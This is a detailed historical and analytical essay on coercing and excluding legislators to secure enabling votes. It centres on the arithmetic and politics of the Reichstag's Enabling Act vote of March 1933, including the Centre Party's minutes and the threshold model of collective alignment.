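# Coercion and exclusion of legislators to secure enabling votes

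## What an enabling vote is and how one can be forced

In an enabling vote, a legislature gives its lawmaking or constitutional powers to the executive. Many such votes have involved no violence. The Reichstag, the German parliament, passed its first enabling act on 4 August 1914, at the start of the First World War, and kept the right to abolish decrees the government made under it. Under the Weimar Republic, founded in 1919, the Reichstag passed about ten more by 1927. Venezuela's legislature has several times given presidents temporary power to legislate on chosen subjects.

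Other governments have obtained the vote by arresting deputies or shutting them out, placing armed men at the chamber, or rewriting the rules for counting. The best documented case is the Reichstag's vote of 23 March 1933, which allowed Adolf Hitler's cabinet to make laws on its own.

There is no sharp line between pressure and coercion. Weimar governments of the early 1920s won two-thirds majorities for their enabling acts partly by warning deputies that the president would otherwise rule by emergency decree. That was hard bargaining over policy, and a deputy who voted no risked only rule by decree. A vote is forced when the threat is to the members themselves or to their ability to vote.

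### What the German act transferred

*The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, an English text published by German History in Documents and Images, has five short articles. Article 1 let the cabinet enact national laws, including the budget and laws authorising state borrowing. Article 2 let those laws deviate from the constitution as long as they did not affect the institution of the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber in which the German state governments sat. It left the president's powers unchanged. Article 3 had the chancellor prepare and publish cabinet laws, which took effect the day after publication unless they named another date. It also exempted them from Articles 68 to 77 of the constitution. Article 4 ended the need for parliamentary consent to treaties that touched on national legislation. Under Article 5, the act would lapse on 1 April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet replaced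 the existing one.

Article 3 exempted cabinet laws from Articles 68 to 77 of the Weimar Constitution, which set out the whole procedure for making law. In the German text, *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (1919), these articles provide that the Reichstag enacts laws, the Reichsrat may object, a third of the Reichstag can delay a law's publication for two months, and voters can demand a referendum. They also contain the two-thirds rule for constitutional amendments, so a single two-thirds vote for the exemption removed the need for any later one. The constitution also required a national law to declare war, and on the plain wording of the two texts, the cabinet could now pass that law too.

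In principle, the Reichstag could still end the act. Article 54 of the constitution obliged ministers to resign if the Reichstag withdrew its confidence, and the act would lapse by its own terms if a new cabinet took office. But the governing parties already held a simple majority, so a no-confidence motion was unlikely to pass. The cabinet could also make laws that departed from the constitution, and the act did not settle whether its protection of the Reichstag as an institution ruled out a law altering Article 54.

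### The rules that make a vote valid

A quorum is the number of members who must be present, or count as present, for a vote to be valid. Full membership is the number of seats fixed by law, whether or not their holders can attend. A supermajority is a required share of votes above one half, such as two thirds.

*Absolute Voting Rules*, by the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2005), splits every voting rule into a multiplier, the share required, and a multiplicand, the group that share is taken from. Vermeule observes that most theory compares multipliers and neglects multiplicands. Legislatures that all claim to use majority rule have different multiplicands. He notes that the United States Congress needs a majority of the members present and voting, while California and Minnesota need a majority of all elected members. The US Supreme Court faced the same ambiguity in 1919 and held that two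 thirds of a quorum in each chamber, rather than two thirds of all members, can override a presidential veto.

The Weimar rule for amendments counted both the full membership and the members present. Article 76, as translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution (August 11, 1919)*, required that "two thirds of the legal number of members are present" and that two thirds of those present consent. The number of votes needed to pass an amendment therefore depended on how many deputies attended. The constitution let the Reichstag set the quorum for ordinary business in its own rules of procedure, but those rules could not change the attendance requirement for amendments, which was fixed in the constitution. However, Article 76 did not define when a member counted as present.

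Parliamentary immunity is a member's legal protection from arrest or prosecution unless the chamber consents. Under Article 37, the authorities needed the Reichstag's permission to arrest a deputy for a crime during a session, unless they caught the deputy in the act or by the end of the next day. The Reichstag could also demand a detained deputy's release for the rest of the session. The chamber controlled both safeguards, so they gave little protection to an opponent whom the majority wanted gone. Article 40a, added later, extended protection to the intervals between sessions and between electoral terms, but only for the Reichstag's presiding officers and members of certain standing committees. An ordinary deputy had no such protection between an election and the first sitting.

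A recorded vote, or roll call, lists by name how each member voted. In either chamber of the US Congress, one fifth of those present can force one. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) treats this as a way for minorities to hold majorities to account. The list also shows anyone who has threatened the members which of them disobeyed. A secret ballot weakens threats against individuals, but it does much less against a threat to punish the whole chamber if the bill fails, because the person making that threat only needs to know the total.

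### Three ways to force the result

Exclusion means keeping elected members from voting, by arresting, expelling or disqualifying them, or by locking them out of the chamber. The remaining assembly is called a rump. Formal procedures can be slow; in Weimar Germany, a special court of three deputies and two judges had to hold a public hearing before deciding whether a deputy had lost a seat. An arrest can be made in a morning, but it leaves the seat in existence, and under some voting rules an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against.

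Intimidation aims to make members who attend vote yes instead of no. It requires a way to watch how they vote and a credible threat of punishment, and armed men inside the chamber provide both. Whether armed men can get in depends on who controls the building. Article 28 of the Weimar Constitution gave police power in the Reichstag building to the Reichstag's president, whom the majority elected. Frightened members may also stay home or abstain, which can have the same effect on the count as arresting them.

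Changing the count means altering who counts as present or how many are enough, without changing any legislator's opinion or restricting their liberty. A chamber can do this without a coup by lowering its quorum, treating absent members as present, or dropping some seats from the total. The US Constitution requires a majority of the House of Representatives to be present to do business, but the House presumes a quorum until someone proves otherwise, and its rules strictly limit when a member may challenge that presumption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the House of Representatives* (2023). In 2020 the House went further and let absent members vote by proxy during public health emergencies, a change that Legislative Procedure's *A Brief History of Legislative Quorums* describes as an apparent breach of the constitution.

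Writing the quorum into a constitution is therefore a partial defence, because someone in the chamber still has to decide who is present. As Vermeule explains in *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure*, each chamber of Congress may determine its own rules except where the constitution fixes them, as it does for voting and quorum rules.

### The arithmetic of exclusion

Let N be the number of seats, A the number of members present and Y the number of yes votes. Consider a bill that needs two thirds, under two different rules.

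- **Two thirds of those present, with a quorum Q:** the bill passes if A ≥ Q and Y ≥ ⅔A.
- **Two thirds of all seats:** the bill passes if Y ≥ ⅔N.

Only one of the two rules depends on attendance (A). A government that can lower A by arresting legislators therefore gains a great deal under the attendance rule and nothing under the full-membership rule.

For example, a 300-seat chamber might have 100 supporters of a bill and 200 opponents. The quorum is 150, and the bill needs the votes of two thirds of the members present. If everyone attends and votes freely, it gets 100 votes and needs 200. If the government detains 150 opponents, the remaining 150 members still form a quorum, and the 100 supporters are enough to pass the bill, although nobody has changed their mind.

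Suppose instead that the bill needs 200 votes whatever the attendance. The same arrests leave the government with 100 votes, so it has to make 100 opponents vote yes. With 150 opponents in custody, only 150 members can vote, and even a unanimous vote would fall 50 short. Under this rule the government can lock out at most 100 opponents, because it needs the others present and frightened enough to vote yes.

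Under the attendance rule, the government can substitute one method for the other. If it excludes x opponents, it must convert at least 100 − ⅔x of those who remain, so every three exclusions reduce the number of conversions it needs by two.

| Opponents excluded | Members present | Opponents to turn, two thirds of those present | Opponents to turn, two thirds of all seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
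| 60 | 240 | 60 | 100 |
| 90 | 210 | 40 | 100 |
| 120 | 180 | 20 | impossible: only 80 remain |
| 150 | 150 | 0 | impossible: only 50 remain |

In the last row, the government can win only by excluding exactly 150 opponents. If it excludes 149, 151 members attend and 100 votes are too few. If it excludes 151, the quorum fails. Even if it excludes exactly 150, any one of the 50 opponents still at liberty can stop the vote by walking out. Each of the 100 supporters is also pivotal, meaning that the result would change if that member voted differently.

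Exclusion alone can pass a bill only if the bill's supporters hold a share of all seats at least equal to the quorum fraction multiplied by the required majority. Here that is one half times two thirds, or one third of the seats, which is exactly what the 100 supporters hold. With the Weimar quorum of two thirds, the minimum rises to four ninths, or 134 of 300 seats. A higher quorum makes exclusion harder to use, but a large enough minority can still use it.

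The opponents' natural response is to walk out, so a government that relies on exclusion may also want to change how members are counted. Suppose the remaining members decide that absent members count towards the quorum but not towards the number of which two thirds must agree. The 50 opponents then cannot block the bill by leaving. A similar change can defeat the full-membership rule. If the chamber may remove the 150 detained members' seats from the total, N falls from 300 to 150, the votes required fall from 200 to 100, and the bill passes. The full-membership rule therefore protects a legislature only while the members present cannot change N. In March 1933 the government's side combined arrests with a change in the Reichstag's attendance rule.

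The effect of an abstention depends on how the voting rule is worded. Article 76 required two thirds of those present to consent, so a deputy who abstained counted against the bill. If a rule counts only members who are present and voting, a member who abstains is left out of the calculation but still counts toward the quorum. Under that rule, a government with 100 supporters in the 300-seat chamber could admit all 200 opponents and frighten 150 of them into abstaining. It would get its two-thirds majority by 100 votes to 50, and the record would show full attendance, well above any quorum.

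Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, argues that under plausible conditions, requiring a majority of all eligible members is better than requiring a majority of those who turn up, partly because it protects majorities from strategic behaviour by minorities. A government with 100 supporters in a chamber of 300 is such a minority, and it can use the police to keep opponents out. But the rule also counts every empty seat as a no, whether its holder is in prison, in hospital or dead, so a chamber that has lost many members to a war or an epidemic may be unable to act when it most needs to.

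### Why the question now arises for automated force

Each of these methods has needed police officers to make the arrests, armed men to stand in the doorway, or a presiding officer to announce the count, and any of these people may refuse. Automated force means military or police units, such as armed drones or robots, that act without a human carrying out each order. It could remove some of those chances to refuse. A legislature might hold a veto over such a force, either through prior authorisation (no force until the legislature votes yes) or through a stop vote (force continues until the legislature votes to end it). The force could then be used against the members voting on it. The evidence on whether they could vote freely concerns human forces. It consists of the vote count of 1933, the minutes and diaries of deputies in Germany's Catholic Centre Party, histories of other assemblies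 that voted after a purge or under guard, the criminal proceedings over the soldiers sent to South Korea's National Assembly in December 2024, formal models and surveys of threatened legislators, and the judgments of courts asked to decide whether a coerced vote is law.

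## What the arrests and the rule change did to the count

The election of 5 March 1933 filled 647 seats in the Reichstag. Article 76 of the constitution required two thirds of the deputies, or 432, to be present for an amendment, and two thirds of those present to vote for it. On 23 March, the Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94. With 538 deputies voting, 359 votes would have been enough.

| Party | Seats | Yes | No | Absent |
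|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Party | 288 | 288 | 0 | 0 |
| German National People's Party (DNVP) | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Centre Party | 73 | 72 | 0 | 1 |
| Bavarian People's Party (BVP) | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Five small parties | 14 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 120 | 0 | 94 | 26 |
| Communists (KPD) | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Total | 647 | 444 | 94 | 109 |

The Nazi Party governed in coalition with the DNVP, a conservative nationalist party. Their 340 seats were enough to pass ordinary laws, but 92 short of two thirds if every deputy attended. The government had shut out all 81 Communists. According to the historian Morsey's collection of documents on the act, *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010), the 26 missing Social Democrats were in custody or had emigrated. Morsey gives the DNVP 53 seats, apparently because he includes the single deputy of a Württemberg farmers'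 league. That would raise the coalition's total by one but leave the overall vote unchanged.

Hitler's ministers discussed how to reach a two-thirds majority well before the vote. On 30 January, at the cabinet's first meeting, the DNVP leader Alfred Hugenberg argued that the government would not get one unless it suppressed the Communist Party. On 15 March the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, told the cabinet that 432 deputies had to attend if the Communists counted towards the total, but only 378 if they were left out, which reduced the total to 566. Frick nevertheless advised against cancelling the Communists' seats and preferred to ban the party.

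Hermann Göring, a cabinet minister and the Reichstag's president, used the lower total of 566 members when he announced the result. He took two thirds of it to get 378, then two thirds of that to get 252 as the number of yes votes required. The jurist Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, found two mistakes. The full membership was still 647, because no law had yet cancelled the Communist seats, and the number of yes votes required should have been two thirds of the 538 deputies present, or 359. Göring's figure of 252 was the minimum with exactly 378 deputies present, and the Nazi Party's 288 deputies could have met it alone. The 444 yes votes also exceeded the correct threshold, so his errors did not change the outcome.

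### What the missing deputies changed

The table below is calculated from the seat totals, and every row except the one for the actual vote is hypothetical. Each row assumes that all members vote yes unless their party is listed as voting no. The row for 566 members excludes only the Communists, while the rows for 538 use the attendance on 23 March.

| Members present | Parties voting no | Yes votes | Needed | Result |
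|---|---|---|---|---|
| 647 | SPD, KPD | 446 | 432 | passes by 14 |
| 647 | SPD, KPD, BVP | 427 | 432 | fails by 5 |
| 647 | SPD, KPD, Centre | 373 | 432 | fails by 59 |
| 566 | SPD | 446 | 378 | passes by 68 |
| 566 | SPD, Centre | 373 | 378 | fails by 5 |
| 538 (actual vote) | SPD | 444 | 359 | passes by 85 |
| 538 | SPD, Centre | 372 | 359 | passes by 13 |
| 538 | SPD, Centre, BVP | 353 | 359 | fails by 6 |

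The act would still have passed if every elected deputy had attended and only the two left-wing parties had voted no. So keeping left-wing deputies away does not fully explain the result. The act also needed yes votes from the other parties, most of which were not in the government.

The margin in a full chamber would have been thin, however. Fifteen deputies changing from yes to no would have defeated the bill, and the BVP alone had 19. The Centre deputies held a trial vote among themselves that afternoon, and Morsey cites a participant's note recording 57 in favour, 9 against and 5 abstentions. If all 647 deputies had attended, those 14 Centre members had refused to vote yes, and the two Centre deputies missing from the tally had voted yes, the bill would have received exactly 432 votes, the minimum it needed. In the actual vote on 23 March, 86 deputies would have had to change from yes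 to no to defeat it.

The absences would have mattered most if the Centre had refused to support the bill. In a full chamber, its refusal would have defeated the bill by a wide margin, but at the actual attendance the bill would still have passed. Removing the Communists accounts for most of that change but not all of it, because if only they had been absent, the government would still have been five votes short. With the Centre against it, the bill would have had 372 votes, which is two thirds of 558. Attendance could have risen by 20 without defeating the bill, so the return of 21 of the 26 missing Social Democrats would have been enough to defeat it.

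The Centre's votes were indispensable in a full chamber and, by a small margin, in a chamber missing only the Communists, but not in the chamber that actually voted. The coalition needed 19 votes from other parties that day, and the BVP had exactly 19. Together they could reach the required 359 even if the Centre and every small party voted no.

German History in Documents and Images makes the common claim that Hitler was 31 votes short after the elimination of the Communists. The seat counts give a gap of 38, because 566 deputies remained without the Communists, a two-thirds majority required 378, and the coalition had 340. The gap would be 31 if seven deputies from the small parties were already on the government's side, but the site gives no calculation. By the day of the vote, attendance had fallen to 538, which reduced the gap to 19.

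The figure of 38 still helps explain the government's planning. With 566 deputies present, the BVP and the small parties could supply only 33 of the missing votes, so the government would have needed at least five from the Centre. Frick's figures of 15 March pointed to that problem, and he could not be sure then how many Social Democrats would attend. The government also had a reason besides the count to want the Centre's support. According to the minutes Morsey prints, Hitler told the cabinet on 20 March that the Centre's agreement would strengthen the government's prestige abroad.

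### Counting absent members as present

At least 432 deputies had to attend, and the Communists in custody could not, so the arrests made it easier for the remaining opponents to block the act by staying away.

In cabinet on 7 March, Göring proposed that deputies who left the chamber to bring attendance below the required figure should lose their free rail passes and allowances for the rest of the electoral term. On 20 March, Frick told the cabinet that the Reichstag should change its rules of procedure so that deputies absent without an excuse counted as present. The next day he and Ernst Oberfohren, who led the DNVP's deputies, introduced the motion.

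The motion added a § 2a that allowed the Reichstag's president to exclude a deputy for up to 60 sitting days for missing sittings or votes without leave. Illness was an excuse only if it made attendance impossible. The motion also amended § 98 so that members who could be excluded under § 2a were counted as present too.

As Schneider points out, the words "could be excluded" meant that the president did not have to exclude deputies before counting them as present. An unexcused absence was enough, and the president alone decided whether an absence was excused. Read literally, the rule might even have covered a deputy in a police cell, who was also absent without leave. That would have let the government arrest deputies and still count them toward the quorum.

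Franz Stöhr, the Nazi deputy who reported to the Reichstag for its rules committee, said that a Social Democrat, Paul Löbe, had correctly described the motion as a way to make obstruction ineffective. Stöhr said its sponsors had admitted this and there was no reason to hide it. He expected the president to be generous with leave of absence, but to distinguish a real need from an absence meant as a protest against the government. The Nazis and the DNVP had themselves used obstruction in early 1931. Stöhr argued that it had then been a moral duty of the opposition, but that obstructing the new government would be a gross breach of duty.

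The Social Democrats objected in committee that the motion changed the constitution. The Nazis had the committee resolve that it did not, and the Centre's representative, Johannes Bell, said the question would be decided elsewhere. The Reichstag adopted the motion at the start of the sitting on 23 March, before Hitler spoke. A change to the rules of procedure needed only an ordinary majority, which the coalition had alone. Schneider considered the change a plain breach of Article 76 and was astonished that the middle parties went along with it.

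### Which walkouts could have worked

The next table is also arithmetic. It subtracts whole parties from the 538 deputies who attended and compares the number remaining with the old quorum and with the lower figure Göring announced.

| Parties that stay away | Members in the hall | Quorum of 432 | Göring's figure of 378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 538 | met | met |
| Centre | 466 | met | met |
| Centre and BVP | 447 | met | met |
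| SPD | 444 | met | met |
| SPD and BVP | 425 | not met | met |
| SPD and Centre | 372 | not met | not met |

The Social Democrats could not have prevented a quorum by themselves, because the 444 members who voted yes were already 12 more than the old rule required. Morsey explains that the government did not need its new rule on the day because 94 Social Democrats attended, but it would have had a quorum without them.

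But the Social Democrats needed only 13 allies. Schneider notes that the BVP would have been enough, and the 13 deputies from the small parties would have been too. A walkout by the Centre without the Social Democrats, however, would have helped the government. With only 466 deputies left in the hall, the requirement would have fallen from 359 yes votes to 311, and 372 deputies were ready to vote yes. The Centre's deputies could do more damage by voting no than by leaving, unless they knew that the Social Democrats would leave too.

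Göring's reduced membership figure, which left out the Communists, lowered the quorum by 54, to 378. That would have been enough to defeat a walkout by the SPD and the BVP, but a walkout by the SPD and the Centre would have left the hall six deputies short. The government needed the change to § 98 to defeat the second walkout.

The rule may also have influenced deputies without being applied. Once the Reichstag had adopted it, a walkout could no longer reliably stop the act, and the obvious alternative for opponents was to vote no. The attendance of 94 Social Democrats is consistent with this, but it does not show that they came because of the rule.

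### Did the absent count against the bill?

Counting absent deputies as present could, in principle, have hurt the government. Article 76 required a quorum to be present and two thirds of those present to agree. If an absent deputy counted as present for both requirements, being absent had the same effect as attending and voting no.

The surviving evidence suggests that the rule was narrower and affected only the quorum. The Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's index to the Reichstag's stenographic reports lists the addition to § 98 under the quorum heading in its entry for *Geschäftsordnung* (rules of procedure). It also describes the absent members as counting when the chamber established whether it had a quorum. Schneider discusses the rule only as a device for securing the quorum. Göring did not add absent deputies to the attendance when he announced how many yes votes were needed, but his calculation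 was wrong in other ways, so it is weak evidence. None of this is an explicit ruling, and the wording of the motion was open to dispute.

The argument did not affect the result on 23 March. The bill received 444 yes votes, and it would have needed only 432 even if all 109 absent deputies had counted as present for both the quorum and the two-thirds majority.

If the SPD and the Centre had walked out together, the result would have depended on which deputies were counted in calculating the two-thirds majority. The 372 deputies left in the hall would all have supported the bill. If only they counted, the bill would have needed 248 votes and passed. If the deputies who had walked out also counted, it would have needed 359 and still passed. If the arrested and other missing deputies counted as well, it would have needed 432 and failed by 60.

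The narrow reading was therefore much more useful to the government. Under it, the coalition's 340 deputies could have amended the constitution with no other members present, if at least 92 absent members qualified under § 2a. A rule adopted by an ordinary majority would have removed the protection the attendance requirement gave a large minority.

Given the votes cast, the act would have passed without either the absences or the rule change. The two measures protected the government against the main ways the middle parties could have joined the Social Democrats to stop the bill, which were voting against it and walking out. With so many opponents absent, the bill could pass even if the Centre voted against it, provided that the BVP still supported it. The rule change protected against a joint walkout.

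### What the government could still have done

Each of these counts changes one group's conduct and unrealistically holds everyone else's fixed. The 446 yes votes in a full chamber are the total only if the middle parties voted as they did under threat, so they do not measure free support. If the government had left the Communists at liberty, deputies might have felt safer refusing, and 15 refusals would have been enough to defeat the bill. If the Centre had decided to vote no, that might also have encouraged the BVP to do the same, and the two parties together could have defeated the bill at the actual attendance.

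But the government could have responded too. On 15 March Göring suggested reaching the majority by ordering some Social Democrats out of the hall. Schneider objects that this would not have addressed Frick's concern about the quorum, because expulsions would have reduced attendance. That is true, but attendance on 23 March was 106 above the old quorum, so the government could have expelled some deputies and still met it. If Göring had removed 28 of the 94 Social Democrats, 510 deputies would have remained, and the coalition's 340 votes were exactly two thirds of 510. The government could then have passed the act even if every other party had voted no, without using the new rule on absent members.

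## What the Centre Party's minutes and diaries show about its yes vote

Every Centre deputy present on 23 March 1933 voted for the Enabling Act, although 14 of them had withheld their support in the party's trial vote that afternoon. The bill would have passed even without the Centre's votes.

Three common explanations for the yes vote are that the deputies were afraid, that they believed Hitler's promises, and that they sympathised with part of his programme. In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff proposed a fourth, that most of the deputies were unsure what to do and settled on one course because each looked to the others. He calls this process collective alignment.

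Morsey prints the party's minutes for 20 to 24 March, along with letters that deputies wrote that week and accounts they gave afterwards, some of them several decades later. The minutes are short summaries, and the speakers had reason to be careful. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from 1930 to 1932, wrote in 1947 that he had spoken cautiously at a board meeting before the vote to avoid ruining the party.

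### From the first talks to the trial vote

Ludwig Kaas, a Catholic priest, chaired the party and led its talks with Hitler. On 20 March he told the board that the decision was harder than the one over the Treaty of Versailles, and that the government was determined to get the powers it wanted. Two days later the board discussed asking for a presidential veto, a shorter term for the act, and an exemption for schools and churches, but it doubted that it could change the text much.

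Kaas saw Hitler again that afternoon. According to Kaas's report to the board, Hitler promised to respect the president's wishes, to set up a committee to discuss new laws, and to take no coercive measures against civil servants who belonged to the Centre. He also said that he would carry out his measures with or without an enabling act, and that he would declare a state of emergency if he did not get one.

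All the party's deputies met at 11.15 on the morning of 23 March. Kaas told them that they had to preserve their soul, but that rejecting the act would have unpleasant consequences for them and for the party. He said that the president, Paul von Hindenburg, had accepted the act, and that if the two-thirds majority failed, the government would get its way by other means. Kaas declined to propose how they should vote.

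Brüning called the bill the most monstrous demand ever made of a parliament. He warned that no one had guaranteed Hitler's promises, and that the Centre Party could not be revived once it was destroyed. He said he could hardly bring himself to vote yes.

The deputies met again after Hitler spoke in the Reichstag. In *Abdication and political collapse*, a summary of his theory published in Politika, Ermakoff names three who declared their opposition at this meeting: Christine Teusch, Helene Weber and Joseph Wirth, another former chancellor. Kaas suggested a trial vote, and 57 of the 71 who took part were in favour. After a long discussion, the minority agreed to vote with the majority for the sake of the party and its future. The meeting ended at five o'clock, a little over an hour before the Reichstag resumed.

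### Fear for oneself and fear for the party

Ermakoff cites the historians Karl Dietrich Bracher and Rudolf Morsey for the view that the deputies would not have given Hitler these powers without Nazi pressure. The letters of the Centre deputy Eugen Bolz, who had been prime minister of Württemberg until that month, support this view. On 22 March he wrote to his wife that the act was outrageous and that the party's predicament would probably drive it to consent.

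Karl Bachem, a party supporter in Cologne, wrote on 25 March that if the party had voted no, the Nazis would probably have smashed it at once and dismissed every civil servant who belonged to it. He thought they might also have beaten its deputies and thrown them out of the hall.

Bachem mostly feared consequences for the party as a whole, and Kaas and Brüning also spoke about the party's survival on 23 March. According to the minutes, neither mentioned his own safety. Jakob Kaiser, a trade unionist who opposed the bill, recalled in 1958 that fear of arrest had turned the mood towards acceptance. The minutes are weak evidence against his account, because few politicians would have wanted such a fear recorded.

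The trial vote is a better test of whether deputies voted yes for fear of being singled out. As Kaiser described it, each deputy wrote a name and a yes or no on a slip that only two tellers saw. A deputy who feared only appearing as an opponent on the public roll call could have written no at little risk, yet four fifths wrote yes, so that fear does not explain most of those votes.

Members may have voted yes in the party's ballot out of fear for the whole party, because a majority for no would have committed it to reject the bill. The ballot may also have felt less secret than intended. Brüning claimed in his memoirs that someone had passed his speech to Göring the same day.

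Ermakoff's main objection to the fear explanation is that the Social Democrats were in more danger and voted no.

### The Social Democrats' debate

Josef Felder, one of the 94 Social Democrats who voted no, described his party's meetings in a 1982 recollection, reprinted in SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Otto Wels* (2008). On 22 March and the following morning, the deputies argued over whether to attend the Reichstag session. Karl Höltermann, the leader of the Reichsbanner, a republican defence league, wanted to send Göring a sharply worded resolution and leave Berlin. Otto Wels, the party's chairman, and the much younger Kurt Schumacher opposed him. Louise Schroeder jumped up and said that nobody should stay away, and that she would go even if the Nazis tore her to pieces. Höltermann's proposal did not win a majority.

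The booklet also includes part of a biography of the deputy Toni Pfülf, who killed herself that June. According to the biography, she feared that foreign observers would notice the appearance of a working parliament more than the party's no vote, but she also recognized the strength of Wels's case for a public refusal. The biographer narrates Pfülf's thoughts much as a novelist would, so this is weaker evidence than Felder's memory.

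The Centre deputy Joseph Joos, who had kept the Social Democrats informed about his party's discussions, came back to them after Hitler's speech and told them to leave or vote yes because their lives were in danger. His colleague Friedrich Dessauer also warned some of them. The Social Democrats still voted no, but they excused several Jewish deputies from attending. Wels was to speak against the act in the Reichstag, and they cut a sentence from his speech that protested against the treatment of the Communists, partly because they expected it to provoke the Nazis into a campaign against party officials throughout the country.

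Felder was writing 49 years later, but the roll call confirms that every Social Democrat who took part voted no. They did so while Nazi paramilitaries stood around their seats, so the threat alone cannot explain why the Centre voted yes.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because Hitler was offering the Centre a bargain. He told Kaas on 22 March that he meant to destroy the "Marxists", which for him included the Social Democrats, so they had less to gain from voting yes. Ermakoff replies that some Social Democrats considered abstaining, hoping the regime would then tolerate them. Joos's advice suggests that he, too, thought a yes vote might protect them.

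### What Hitler promised

After Kaas's second talk with Hitler, the Centre drafted the assurances it wanted and sent them to the chancellery late that evening. Morsey prints the draft beside the matching passages from the speech Hitler gave the next day.

| Subject | The Centre's draft | Hitler's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Committee to discuss new laws | The government will set one up | No promise of a committee |
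| Judges | No attack on their independence | They keep their posts, but their judgments must be flexible enough to preserve society |
| Equality before the law | For all who support the fight against subversion | For all who do not withhold support from the government |
| Churches | Existing rights and treaties remain | Existing rights and treaties remain |
| President | The government will act in agreement with him | The government will always seek agreement with him |

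Hitler gave the Centre most of what it wanted on the churches and less on the courts. His version of equality before the law threatened any party that opposed him, but the Centre's own draft had already limited equality to the government's allies.

The deputies also expected a letter confirming the promises. Brüning recalled that the prospect of it weakened resistance within the party, although he saw it as a theoretical safeguard at best. When the deputies met again at 9.30 on the morning after the vote, Hackelsberger, one of Kaas's fellow negotiators, told them the letter was on its way, but it never came.

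At 11.30 that morning, Hitler told his cabinet that the promised committee would meet only when the government found it useful and would have no influence on decisions. On 30 March he obtained a presidential decree that removed every requirement in existing laws to consult Reichstag committees.

Hitler deceived the Centre about particular promises, but after the war some deputies claimed a much broader deception. Oskar Farny wrote in a denazification questionnaire that nobody in 1933 knew which course Hitler would take, or could have imagined that Germany had fallen into the hands of such a liar. The Allies used these questionnaires to judge people's conduct under the Nazis, so Farny had a strong reason to claim ignorance. In a 1953 letter to a newspaper, he remembered the days of the vote as a time of political distress and troubled conscience, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing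 what was at stake.

Ermakoff shows that the party had warned of this danger. In February Bolz denounced the Nazi idea of a state that could do anything it liked. In early March Kaas said in a speech in Cologne that his party would never tolerate one party's monopoly over Germany. A confidential memo for party officials that month recalled what had happened to the Catholic party in Fascist Italy. Ermakoff concludes that the misjudgement argument lacks credibility.

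He is right about Hitler's aims, but a deputy could know that Hitler wanted a dictatorship and still overrate the Centre's power to bargain with him. According to Kaiser, Adam Stegerwald, who had taken part in the talks, shouted at him that Hitler could not govern without the Centre and would have to bring it into the government within days. That was a serious misjudgement, but Stegerwald could have made it knowing full well what the Nazis wanted. The story rests on Kaiser's memory 25 years later, however, and he had been on the other side of the argument.

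### Sympathy with the new government

Some historians argue that the Centre was never fully committed to parliamentary democracy and looked for common ground with the Nazis. Since October 1932, Kaas had called for the parties to rally together, and in the Reichstag he presented the yes vote as part of that effort. Bachem noted two days later that parliamentary government had run its course. He thought the party, having cooperated with the Social Democrats in 1919, could now do the same with the Nazis and try to gain some influence. For the moment, he thought, protection from communism mattered most. But he also wrote that what had happened no longer had anything to do with law, freedom or the constitution.

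The Church's interests also mattered. Brüning recalled that Kaas's resistance weakened once Hitler spoke of a concordat, a treaty between Germany and the Vatican.

Ermakoff objects that people who welcome a decision do not agonise over it. He quotes Brüning's attack on the bill, and a letter in which Dessauer called the decision one of the hardest of his life. But neither man seems to have supported the bill in the trial vote. A colleague, Hermann-Joseph Schmitt, recalled in 1960 that both had voted no, while Kaiser had heard that Brüning, and possibly Dessauer, had handed in a blank slip. Their distress is therefore poor evidence of how the 57 who voted yes felt, and some of the 57 may have found the choice much easier.

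### How alignment works

Ermakoff assumes that a few members of a threatened group will give in and a few will refuse, whatever the others do, while most are unsure and do not want to stand alone. The unsure members wait for a sign of what their colleagues will do, but if everyone is waiting, nobody gives one.

In a remark that Ermakoff thinks sums up the situation, Kaas told the deputies on 23 March that nobody could take responsibility for an individual vote and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". If everyone voted the same way, no single deputy would have to answer for the result.

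Ermakoff's source for the remark is a text by the Centre deputy Clara Siebert, not the minutes. He describes the text as diary notes, but Morsey's table of contents dates it to 1945 and lists it among the later statements of former deputies. Siebert may have copied it from notes she made at the time, but the date makes it less reliable than the minutes. The minutes do confirm the importance of unity. On 24 March Kaas told the deputies that he was pleased they had voted as one and that this had gained and saved a great deal.

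In Ermakoff's account, members may align by following colleagues who have already committed themselves, by finding out in private conversations what others intend, or by guessing how a public event, such as Hitler's speech, will affect everyone else.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the first of these processes in 1978 with the idea of a threshold. Here, a deputy's threshold is the number of colleagues who must already have declared for yes before that deputy will do so too. Imagine ten deputies, A to J, with thresholds from 0 to 9:

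1. A has a threshold of 0 and declares for yes without waiting for anyone.
2. B needs one colleague to go first, sees A, and joins.
3. C needs two, sees A and B, and joins.
4. The same happens with each of the others until J, who needs nine, makes the vote unanimous.

With B's threshold raised from 1 to 2 and the other nine unchanged, A still declares for yes, but nobody follows, because B and C are each waiting for two colleagues and everyone else is waiting for more. If deputies who have not declared for yes vote no, the result changes from 10–0 in favour to 9–1 against. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, so an observer who questioned all ten deputies beforehand would find the two groups almost identical.

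A trial vote can start the process again. Suppose that in the second group B to H privately prefer yes but will not say so before others do, while I and J are opposed. On a written ballot, A to H all vote yes, and the chairman announces eight votes in favour. I, whose threshold is 8, then gives way, and J follows. The ballot has shown the deputies that most of them prefer yes, without changing anyone's opinion of the bill.

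The Centre's trial vote fits this pattern. About eight in ten deputies voted yes, and the rest then joined them. Kaiser said in 1948 that he had argued for rejection and then given in when the majority pressed for solidarity. Brüning wrote in his memoirs that colleagues who had voted no with him, including Wirth, urged him to give way. Another deputy, Carl Ulitzka, told him that a break would leave Catholics too confused to resist even on religious matters.

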